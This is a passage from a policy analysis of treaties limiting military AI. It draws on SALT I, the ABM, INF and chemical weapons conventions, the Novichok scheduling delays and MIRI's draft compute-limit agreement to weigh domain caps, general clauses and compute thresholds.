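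Displacement is more plausible for the Soviet Union, which had been deploying about 200 new intercontinental missiles a year until the freeze stopped it. Several years later, Soviet warheads began to multiply. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, attributes the growth on land-based missiles to MIRVs, which SALT I did not limit and its successor limited only moderately. But according to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, the Soviet Union had deployable MIRVs about five years later than the United States did. Even without the freeze, Soviet warheads would have multiplied in the later 1970s, once the technology was ready, and the Soviet Union might have put MIRVs on even more missiles.

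The negotiators knew about MIRVs when they left them out. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a Time essay by a former member of the Nixon administration, explains why the American side did so. President Johnson had decided to build them, and they were the only new strategic offensive program with funding at a time when the number of Soviet missiles was growing fast. Officials doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and Soviet negotiators ignored hints about discussing a ban. The American lead in warheads also offset the Soviet lead in launchers.

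Some in the State Department supported a MIRV ban, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed them, according to the summary of the Wilson Center working paper *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. The paper argues that SALT I spurred the arms race, and that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority but misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) describes such motives as common. States negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely, and he finds all of these purposes in the treaty on missile defenses that accompanied SALT I.

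The same could happen with a list of AI domains. A state that expected to lead in persuasion might argue for a cap on cyber operations and not mention persuasion. Better forecasting would not fix this omission, because it would result from what the negotiators already knew.

Domestic politics can also add to the effort outside the cap, because a government that needs votes for a treaty may have to promise more spending on whatever the treaty leaves out. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which is critical of arms control, points out that the Nixon and Carter administrations presented the SALT agreements as good for American security only if key nuclear modernization programs went ahead.

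SALT I restricted how many missiles each side could add but not how many warheads each missile could carry, which made extra warheads per missile more valuable. It probably did not start the growth in warheads, since both countries already had reasons to want MIRVs. Some limits on AI would similarly restrict one input and leave others open. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving under a cap on the computing power used in training, because developers could still improve their data and algorithms.

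### Fifty units of effort

A small illustrative model can separate the effects that are mixed together in the historical cases. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured such values for real AI programs.

Suppose a state has 50 units of effort to divide among three military domains. If it puts *r* units into a domain, it gains a capability of *v*√*r*, where *v* measures how useful that domain is. The values of *v* are 5, 4 and 3. The square root makes returns diminish, so four times the effort produces only twice the capability.

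The state does best when one more unit would add the same amount in every domain, because otherwise it could gain by moving a unit from one domain to another. One more unit adds about *v*/(2√*r*), so the best division makes *r* proportional to *v*². That gives 25, 16 and 9 units, at which point one more unit would add about 0.5 in any domain. Total capability is 5 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 50.

Now suppose a treaty caps the first domain at 4 units. The state has 46 left and divides them between the other two domains in the ratio 16 to 9. Each cell in the table shows effort, followed by the capability it produces.

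| Rule | First domain | Second domain | Third domain | Total capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 25 → 25 | 16 → 16 | 9 → 9 | 50 |
| First capped at 4, spare effort leaves the military | 4 → 10 | 16 → 16 | 9 → 9 | 35 |
| First capped at 4, spare effort moves | 4 → 10 | 29.4 → 21.7 | 16.6 → 12.2 | 43.9 |
| First capped at 12, spare effort moves | 12 → 17.3 | 24.3 → 19.7 | 13.7 → 11.1 | 48.1 |
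| First capped at 4 and second at 16 | 4 → 10 | 16 → 16 | 30 → 16.4 | 42.4 |

The cap of 4 units makes the state weaker overall, but by less than the drafters might hope. If the state returned its 21 spare units to the civilian economy, as some politicians in 1922 wanted, its capability would fall by 15. Because it moves them to other domains, its capability falls by only about 6. Displacement recovers roughly three-fifths of the loss, but never all of it, because the units go to domains where returns are already diminishing.

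A lower total capability is reassuring only if no single domain is enough to win a war. Suppose the second domain becomes decisive once a state spends more than 25 units on it, perhaps because the tools then work well enough to disable a whole army at once. Without a cap, the state spends 16 units on the second domain and stays below the threshold. With the first domain capped at 4 units, it spends 29.4 on the second and crosses the threshold, even though its total capability has fallen.

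A milder cap would avoid this. If the treaty allowed 12 units in the first domain, spending on the second would stop at 24.3. Any cap stricter than about 11 units pushes the state over the threshold. Adding the second domain to the list does not necessarily help. In the last row of the table, the state puts 30 units into the third domain, which would be enough to cross a similar threshold there. The drafters could cap that domain too, but the effort might move again if there were more than three domains.

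The state spreads the displaced effort across the uncapped domains because returns diminish. If returns increased with effort, so that large programs were more productive per unit than small ones, the state would put all 46 remaining units into the second domain. Increasing returns might be realistic for AI if a domain needs a huge amount of data or a large test range before anything works.

The cap also makes cheating more tempting, and the temptation grows as the cap gets stricter. With only 4 units in the capped first domain, one more would add about 1.25 to capability, while one more in either of the other domains would add about 0.37. A secret program in the capped domain would therefore add more than three times as much capability per unit as a lawful program elsewhere.

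### When the state is wrong about what matters

A cap cannot raise the total capability that a well-informed state expects to achieve, because the state could have chosen the same division of effort without it. But a cap can raise the real capability of a state that is wrong about which domains matter. Suppose the state believes that the values of *v* are 5, 4 and 3, when they are really 3, 4 and 5. It still spends 25, 16 and 9 units, and its real capability is 46. A cap of 4 units on the first domain raises this to about 48 by forcing the state to move effort away from the domain it overrates.

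The Washington treaty may have made the American and Japanese navies stronger than their own plans would have, if it got large carriers to sea sooner. Admirals had planned to use the hulls that were converted into carriers as battleships or battlecruisers, but carriers turned out to be more important in the Pacific war twenty years later. German officers made the opposite error with the V-2, which they overrated as a substitute for restricted weapons. Negotiators cannot know in advance whether a rival is underrating or overrating a substitute, and the record of forecasting suggests they may make the same error.

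These totals also describe only one state, while the danger of war depends partly on the gap between rivals. A rival might have the same 50 units and be equally good in the first and third domains, but only half as good in the second, where its *v* is 2. Without a cap, the rival's best total is 43.6, so it trails the first state by 6.4. If a treaty caps both states at 4 units in the first domain, the rival's best total falls to 34.5 and it trails by 9.5. Both states are weaker, but the leader's margin has grown by almost half because the cap has shifted competition toward the second domain, where the leader is better.

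The treaty would instead have narrowed the gap if the first state had been ahead only in the capped domain. Each government will try to work out whether a cap would widen or narrow its gap with the other, which is another reason to expect hard bargaining over what goes on the list.

### Teachers and test scores

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed how an employer should pay someone who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. Paying teachers according to test scores, for example, gives them a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on things that tests don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity. A stronger reward for the measured task draws more effort away from the others. The best contract may therefore offer only weak incentives, or even a fixed salary.

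A domain cap works in the opposite direction, discouraging the measured activity and so encouraging the others. The conclusion still partly applies, because strong pressure on the measured activity can do harm when the unmeasured ones matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the state crossed a threshold under the cap of 4 units but not under the cap of 12. The analogy is incomplete because a school wants teachers to put effort into unmeasured tasks, whereas the parties to a treaty would fear effort going into unmeasured activities.

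The multitask result also depends on the tasks competing for the same time. If working on one task makes another easier, discouraging the first also discourages the second. AI domains can be linked like this. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at cyber operations to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If a cyber cap forced a laboratory to hold back those general abilities, its tools for planning supplies or sanctions might get worse too. Displacement is a greater danger when each domain needs its own data, specialists and testing, because a cap in one domain then frees resources without damaging the others.

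Before drafting, negotiators could check whether the same teams and models serve several domains. If they do, a cap on one domain will probably restrain work in neighboring domains too. If an army runs a separate program for each domain, a cap on one will mainly shift its budget to the others.

### Moving the tests underground

Partial limits have done considerable good even when states moved their effort elsewhere. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and went on developing warheads, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. But radioactive fallout came mainly from explosions in the open air, and it declined in the following years even though France and China stayed outside the treaty and continued to test in the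 atmosphere. Although the American and Soviet shift underground was nearly complete, the treaty still protected people because underground tests released much less fallout.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and each side kept thousands of longer-range warheads that could destroy the same cities. The missiles it removed were especially dangerous in a crisis because they could reach targets in Europe within minutes, leaving leaders hardly any time to check whether a warning was real. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American think tank CNAS, counts the INF Treaty among agreements that succeeded at least temporarily. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States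 withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

A convenient substitute can even make a ban possible. CNAS gives the example of lasers that permanently blind people. States agreed to ban these partly because they could still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have a similar effect on the battlefield. CNAS also cites legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's finding that a ban is more likely to work when it is narrow and clearly defines what it permits. States may therefore be most likely to obey the limits that cover the least.

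Partial coverage helps most when the named tool causes a harm that its substitutes do not. A cap on AI that breaks into nuclear warning systems could meet this condition. If the displaced programmers went to work on army logistics, their software might strengthen the army, but it would be much less likely to make a government think that missiles were coming. As with the INF Treaty, the cap could help without reducing total military power.

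Partial coverage can also help when the uncapped alternatives are poor, when governments take the savings out of the military budget, or when the cap also restrains neighboring domains that use the same models. Even delaying a dangerous tool can help if it gives defenders time to repair their software and the repairs don't depend on the restricted tool.

The case for a partial cap is weakest when the parties fear defeat by any means and some unlisted domain is close to becoming decisive. A general staff then gains little from knowing that its rival gave up the best cyber tools if the rival used the money to build a campaign planner that wins the war. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty knew which tests to name because fallout could be measured and traced to its cause. Negotiators who want to prevent a decisive advantage would need to know how close each unlisted domain is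 to becoming decisive, but the coverage problem is that they can't see this.

They could still reduce the risk by choosing a moderate ceiling at first, watching where the displaced money and specialists go, and agreeing in advance on how to respond, perhaps with a clause for unforeseen weapons. The naval powers had eight years between the Washington and London treaties to see what their shipyards were building, and cruisers take years to build and are hard to hide. Monitors of military AI would probably have less time, because a software team can switch to a different application in a week.

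## Can a treaty cover domains it does not name?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans even chemical weapons invented after diplomats wrote it. Article II, in NTI's copy, defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and keeps only the types and quantities that fit that use. Lawyers call this the *general-purpose criterion*. Chlorine kept for treating water is legal, for example, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army plans to release it on enemy troops.

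The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers weapons it does not name. It bans germs and toxins that a state holds without a peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. This general wording has always covered genetically engineered germs, which a list written in 1972 would have left out because biologists were only just learning to splice genes between organisms.

A similar clause might solve the coverage problem for AI, but it would be harder to write than the clauses in these two conventions. A chemist can establish that a substance is toxic without knowing its intended use, but nobody has a comparable test for "decisive". The parties also gave up poison weapons altogether, so officials don't have to decide how much military advantage from poison is too much. A clause on AI would have to leave most military AI legal and forbid only the part that gives one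 side too large a lead.

### The poison that was on no list

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals. Until 2020 it did not include the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists reportedly developed.

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The general-purpose criterion already banned the poison as a weapon. But a state that made a few grams of it to test antidotes did not have to report the work under the rules for scheduled nerve agents such as sarin, and inspectors had no routine reason to visit the laboratory.

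The omission was not simply an oversight. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, explains that rumors about these agents had circulated for years. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, considered the agents in 2011 but could not confirm any of the conflicting published accounts of their chemical structures. A government that knew the real structures had good reason to keep them secret.

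When the parties did update the schedules, they tried to cover variants. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals instead of single compounds. Kelle counts about 300 billion possible combinations of the side chains that the wording allows. Russia objected that some of these substances might not be very toxic, while academic critics thought the families still left out too much. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical that combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither.

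The general-purpose criterion also covered that poison, but it could not establish who had used the poison. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally put questions to Russia. According to Kelle, Russia sent a long set of documents that did not address the questions and accused four European governments of misusing the convention. By November, 55 states had repeated the request for answers, but none had demanded a challenge inspection, the convention's procedure for investigating a suspected violation.

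Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, concludes that no list will ever be complete, but he still values the schedules as a tool for inspectors. In an AI treaty, a general clause could likewise define what is illegal, while *L*, the list of named domains, would only determine where inspectors look first. Leaving a domain off the list would give the parties less warning of a tool in that domain, but it would not make the tool legal. This would improve on a closed list, provided that someone detected the tool before it was used to win a war.

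### Lasers and "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles. Those defenses then consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but the American and Soviet negotiators knew that something else, such as a laser, might replace them. They addressed future systems "based on other physical principles" in Agreed Statement D, reproduced in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). If anyone created such a system, specific limits on it "would be subject to discussion" and then to agreement.

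A separate article banned the development, testing and deployment of any space-based missile defense, according to NTI's summary of the treaty. On the *narrow* reading, the United States could not test an anti-missile laser in orbit, because the treaty defined a missile defense by its function and a laser that destroys missiles performs that function. On the *broad* reading, the ban covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. Supporters of this reading argued that Statement D would have been pointless if the treaty's main text already applied to lasers. They thought testing was allowed because the statement mentioned only an obligation not to deploy.

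The question became urgent after President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on missile defense that included space weapons. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading in a television interview. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* describes the reaction. The Soviet government said the program, if carried out, would violate the treaty. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty. Many European allies also opposed the new reading. Within weeks Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the United States would keep to the narrow reading, though his government still considered the broad one justified.

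American officials and senators went on arguing over the treaty. In 1987 the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, gave Congress a study that supported the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. Senator Sam Nunn reached the opposite conclusion, mainly from what the Nixon administration had told senators before the Senate approved the treaty. Under a third reading, the United States could deploy the new weapons as well as test them.

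In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Paul Nitze and John Rhinelander, two Americans who had worked on the treaty, agree that the real issue was what counts as a "component". For example, a sensor in orbit that tracks missiles might be a substitute for a radar, which the treaty restricted, or only an aid to one. FAS similarly complained in 1987 that the treaty gave too little guidance on its critical terms. To make the general clause usable, Nitze and a Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Velikhov, had drawn up a list of the new technologies, including lasers and particle beams. Velikhov's approach would have set a numerical threshold for each, much as the treaty already did for radars.

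The clause had some value. The United States kept to the narrow reading in practice, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. But the wording had not settled the dispute. Allies and senators had restrained the Reagan administration, whose officials had seen the political danger immediately. In an October memo, Nitze (1985) urged the government to assure Congress and the allies that the program would not expand beyond what it had already described.

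New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, contained a weaker provision. If either country believed that "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, it could raise the matter in a joint commission, but neither had to stop work or agree to anything. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Neither weapon fit the treaty's definitions, and the two governments never agreed on limits for either. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

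### One clause, three tools

A general clause for AI might read: "No party shall develop or deploy any AI system that would let it disarm or coerce another party without effective response." This clause names no domain and covers war-winning advantages, the level at which caps make the most sense. Three hypothetical tools illustrate how it would work.

Suppose country A builds a tool that finds software flaws, and A's own tests suggest it could shut down 95 of the 100 command posts that country B relies on. This is close to Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike", and the clause seems intended to cover it. A's lawyers argue that B still has an effective response, because the five surviving posts could order a nuclear strike. B's lawyers answer that nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a computer failure. B would reveal its weakness to every rival just by complaining. To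 settle the argument, A would also have to reveal how its tool works, and B would have to reveal how many posts would survive.

The second tool is a logistics planner. It raises the number of troops A can supply on an island it wants to invade from 40,000, which is too few to win, to 60,000, which is enough to force B to surrender. A would lose without the planner, but it would also lose without its ships, fuel or soldiers. If a system breaches the clause whenever the outcome would have been different without it, the planner is illegal, and so is any navigation software the fleet needs to sail. If a system breaches the clause only when it is enough to win on its own, no planner could ever do so.

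The clause separates an army's routing program from a parcel company's, which some other wordings failed to do. A parcel company cannot coerce a country, so its copy stays legal without a special exemption. But the legality of the army's copy depends on the rest of the army. If A buys 20 more landing ships, a routing program that was legal last year may become illegal, even though its code has not changed.

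The third tool speeds up research in materials and chip design and has no military function. A and B start with economies of the same size, but the tool lets A grow at 8 percent a year while B grows at 2 percent. A's economy is about 1.8 times the size of B's after ten years and about 3.1 times after twenty, which may be enough to outbuild B in every kind of weapon. In the first year, B could not plausibly claim that the tool lets A coerce anyone. By the twentieth, the claim might be true, but factories and hospitals would depend on the tool, and B would have little power left to make A give it up. In RAND's simulation of two economies, a follower who waited too long could also often no longer stop the leader.

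The clause therefore works best for a tool that acts suddenly and needs little else, and hardly works for one whose effects build up over decades. The drafters could improve it by reversing the burden of proof. If B had reasonable grounds for suspicion, A would have to explain why its system did not breach the clause, perhaps to neutral experts who promised secrecy. This would help B more with the cyber tool than with the research tool, because the missing evidence about the research tool does not exist yet and A could not provide it.

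### What general words cost

In a 1992 paper, the legal economist Louis Kaplow analyzed when lawmakers should use precise rules and when they should use vague standards. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The main difference, Kaplow argued, is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a standard leaves much of that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards, but less work each time someone applies them.

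Precise rules suit behavior that happens often and in similar ways. Suppose a precise cap takes negotiators 100 days to write and each later dispute about it takes 2 days to resolve, while a general clause takes 10 days to write and 20 days per dispute. After five disputes, both have taken 110 days, and with any more disputes the precise cap takes less total time. If a domain never produces a dispute, the general clause saves 90 days. Negotiators facing dozens of possible domains, most of which would never become decisive, would therefore have good reason to write precise caps for a few and cover the rest with a general clause.

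The argument assumes that somebody will eventually decide what the standard means. A speeding driver faces a judge whose decision the police will enforce, but in the ABM dispute each government was its own judge. It took two years of argument in Washington just to establish the American position. If two rivals disagreed about whether the clause covered a cyber tool that might disable an army, the dispute might lead to a military crisis rather than 20 days of legal work.

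In 2002, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi studied the related question of why people write contracts with gaps. In their model, it takes effort to describe what each party must do and under what circumstances. To save effort, the parties can write a *rigid* duty that stays the same whatever happens, or they can say nothing and leave the other party *discretion*. Duties that change with circumstances are worth the extra drafting only where the stakes are high enough.

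A domain cap with a fixed threshold is a rigid duty, while an unlisted domain is left to each party's discretion. By this reasoning, negotiators should save their most careful drafting for the domains that matter most, but they cannot identify those domains. The parties in Battigalli and Maggi's model know what might happen and find it burdensome to write down, whereas negotiators on military AI would not know what to write even if drafting took no effort. The model explains why a sensible treaty might deliberately leave out minor domains, but it is less helpful for a decisive domain that nobody has thought of.

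### Who obeys a vague duty?

A simpler objection from critics of arms control is that a vague duty restrains only governments that obey the law. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply it to every AI treaty, vague or precise. They argue that American law would make companies in the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China complied. They also think the cheating side would learn more about the restricted technology than the side that had stopped working on it. As examples of broken promises, they cite Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

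One of Dodge and Hochberg's examples from American domestic policy involves a vague duty. In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, in what they call very vague language, that the company must treat its newest models as export-controlled. They say it was unclear whether the order restricted the models themselves, their use or both, and that it led to the models' withdrawal from public release. A company that fears punishment may obey the strictest reading of an unclear order, but a government that fears no court can choose the loosest reading.

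The history of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had a broad general clause but no inspectors, suggests that broad wording alone does not secure compliance. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the world's largest germ weapons program, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

The ABM Treaty partly supports this objection. The United States, with its independent courts and free press, announced the loose reading of the clause on future weapons. Congress and the allies then held it to the strict reading, and no Soviet institution could have restrained Moscow in that way. But a precise rule about something visible worked against a government that was willing to cheat. When the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, American satellites spotted it, and Soviet leaders eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take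 the radar down.

This suggests a treaty should rely on general words only where a party could detect a violation or survive it. The treaty should still include a general clause, because without one the unlisted tool is legal for everybody, including the government that would have cheated. But the law-abiding party should plan its defenses as though the clause did not exist, and it needs a quick way out of the treaty if it discovers cheating. Dodge and Hochberg would probably say that cheating on AI cannot be discovered. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. The argument is strong for general models. A narrow tool might be easier to recognize from what it does, but an inspector would first have to find it.

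*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to make compliance with treaties automatic by using AI agents, systems that carry out instructions over many steps. These agents would do what their government told them unless an action broke the terms of a designated treaty. An agent planning a cyber operation, for example, would read the treaty and refuse to continue if it judged the operation illegal. The proposal aims to reduce the need for the parties to intrusively monitor everything each agent does. The agents could interpret the text by the ordinary international rules on treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes.

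The idea might help with a general clause in one way: before signing, both governments could give the same model a thousand invented cases and see where its answers surprised them. If Soviet and American negotiators had been able to do this in 1972, they would surely have included an orbiting laser among the cases, and they could have added a sentence saying whether the treaty covered it.

Once the treaty was in force, the difficulties would return. Applying the sample clause would require knowing whether the rival had an effective response, which the rival keeps secret. An agent might also have access to only part of the work. If it is improving one routing program, it cannot determine whether the ships the program will serve would decide whether an invasion succeeds. Each government would choose how its own agents interpreted the disputed words, so in 1985 American agents might have followed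 Sofaer and Soviet agents the narrow reading. A government could also run a copy of the model without the treaty, so inspectors would still have to check which copy it was using.

An agent that can interpret a treaty, understand military plans and carry out the work is a capable general system. A strict generality limit in the kind of agreement discussed here might forbid such an agent. That would leave only narrow tools, such as programs that calculate artillery ranges, which cannot refuse an order on legal grounds.

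### From Salisbury to the schedules

If a general clause is too vague to rely on, the parties can keep adding names to the list. The Novichok case shows how long that can take, even with a procedure designed for it. The dates come from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW (2019), a later notice to governments.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
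|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | |
| Three states propose new entries | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Executive Council recommends them | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Conference of all parties adopts them | 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| Director-General notifies governments | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| New entries take effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The whole process took 826 days, or about 27 months. OPCW documents avoid the word Novichok, but the British ambassador, Peter Wilson, confirmed in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the controls covered the agent used in Salisbury. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained what governments would have to declare. National rules took longer still, and the American regulation applying the change (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) took effect seven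 months after the treaty's new entries did.

A single objection caused much of the delay. Under the convention, a change the Executive Council recommends becomes final if no party objects within 90 days. Russia objected on 9 April 2019, so the question went to the annual conference. Without that objection, the entries could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier than they did.

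Russia also made proposals, which included two families of nerve agents that the US Army had patented in the 1980s. According to Kelle, the conference finally adopted the American-led and Russian proposals together. A state whose secret tool was about to go on a list of AI domains could respond in the same way, by naming whatever its rival was working on, which might improve the list but would not speed up the process.

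The 27-month delay did limited harm because nerve agents change slowly, but AI changes much faster. METR, an American research group, estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling about every seven months. More recent estimates are closer to four months. The table shows how much task length would grow during the Novichok process and two quicker versions of it.

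| Procedure | Months after the attack | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 27 | 108 times | 14 times |
| Nobody objects | 19 | 27 times | 7 times |
| Council's recommendation takes effect at once | 10 | 6 times | 3 times |

At the faster rate, 27 months allows 6.75 doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. A threshold negotiators chose at the start of that period would be badly out of date by the end.

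The figures show only how much the technology might change while diplomats were dealing with one entry, not how much military power would change. An AI system that can work for 100 hours instead of one does not make an army 100 times stronger, and it may make no difference if the army is short of fuel. The figures also depend on the trends continuing and on somebody noticing the new tool on the first day. The Novichok process began with a public attack, but a secret AI logistics planner might leave no such evidence.

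### Faster ways to add a name

The procedure for adding an entry matters most when one party opposes the addition. Under a consensus rule, like the one that governs the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, that party can block the entry indefinitely. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a two-thirds majority decide a substantive question if its parties cannot reach consensus, so Russia was able to delay the Novichok entries but probably not to stop them. However, a great power that lost a vote about its own best weapon might leave the treaty. In an agreement between only the United States and China, a majority would require both of them.

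The parties could instead delegate the decision to an expert body, as the European Union did in its AI Act. The first draft, in April 2021, put heavier duties on a list of risky uses, such as hiring and policing, but had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added separate duties for such models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the draft. The act does not cover military systems, but its drafters had the same problem as the negotiators of a domain list.

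The final act lets the European Commission add risky uses without new legislation, but only within eight broad areas that legislators had already named. The Commission can add a new kind of hiring software because employment is on the list, but it cannot add a ninth area. A military treaty with a similar provision could add convoy planning under "logistics" fairly quickly, while a domain that nobody had foreseen would need a new negotiation. To cover unforeseen domains, governments would have to let officials restrict any military activity, which they would be very reluctant to do.

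A treaty could also use *provisional listing*, which restricts a domain temporarily while the parties assess it. Under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, a United Nations commission can tell governments to control a substance temporarily while experts assess it. In a treaty on AI, each party might have the right to freeze one new domain a year, for six months, while both sides examined the evidence. Because the freeze would begin before they reached a decision, a state could not delay it by prolonging the argument. The right would be easy to abuse, because a state could freeze whichever domain its rival was leading in. Limiting each party to one freeze a year would make it choose more carefully, but would not prevent this abuse.

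*Expiry dates* address the opposite mistake, which is capping a harmless domain. If each entry lapsed after three years unless the parties renewed it, the cap would eventually disappear without anyone having to admit an error. But a useful cap could lapse too, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons did once airships worked. An expiry date suits a domain that the parties added as a precaution better than one where a state already has a dangerous tool.

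Finke combines several of these methods in a proposal to limit the computing power used to train AI. The limit would last five years, while a new international organization worked out conditions for safely relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by another two or end it. Any state could leave in extraordinary circumstances, since a signatory might need to respond if an outsider started to catch up. It would have to give four months' notice, which is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data center.

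This organization would not choose domains. In Finke's scheme, the restriction applies while experts and governments argue about how to lift it, so delay keeps AI limited, at least until the five years run out. Delay has the opposite effect when governments argue about whether to add a domain to a list, because the tool stays legal until they agree. The parties could have a similar organization propose new domains as well, and let it impose a temporary freeze while they decided. They would also have to let it see what their military laboratories were building, since it could not propose a cap on a tool it did not know about.

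## Would limits on compute or a list of permitted tools avoid the problem?

Training a powerful AI model takes a lot of computing power, or *compute*, and inspectors can count chips without knowing what anyone plans to do with the model. Negotiators could therefore limit compute without naming any domains. They could also list the tools that states may use and forbid the rest.

### A limit counted in operations

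In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft of an agreement that limits compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

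| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a finished system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. Compute becomes a worse stand-in for ability over time because algorithms improve. By an estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research on general-purpose training methods, on training spread across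 many sites, and on AI chips.

The draft's stated aim is to halt dangerous progress while keeping "current, safe AI applications", so countries could continue running the models they already had. As of its August 2025 assessment, no existing model seemed very dangerous to run. But an agreement signed on the same terms now would leave Mythos Preview in use, despite its skill at cyber operations. Scher and colleagues warned that a late agreement would need more invasive controls on running models as well as on training them.

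Under the draft, research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Examples include drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks. A technical body could also exempt self-driving vehicles or medical technology from the compute limits, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

No article in the draft caps or exempts military AI. The main concession to armed forces is that sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. Inspectors would still look for work that might lead to superintelligence, which would not include an excellent targeting program. This fits the draft's purpose of preventing superintelligence. But the technical body would also test new models, and the commentary suggests checking whether they are becoming dangerous "in specific domains", so somebody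 would have to choose those domains.

An army could also start from an existing general model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per model parameter for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). With 10²² FLOP, an army could train such a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens of supply records and war-game reports without asking anyone. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips could do this in about a week. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, and the draft lets an owner keep that many outside monitored facilities.

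### Proteins, weather and Go

Some of the strongest narrow systems needed little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used a hundred-thousandth as much as the language model GPT-4, according to the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts GPT-4 above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put AlphaFold above 10²⁰.

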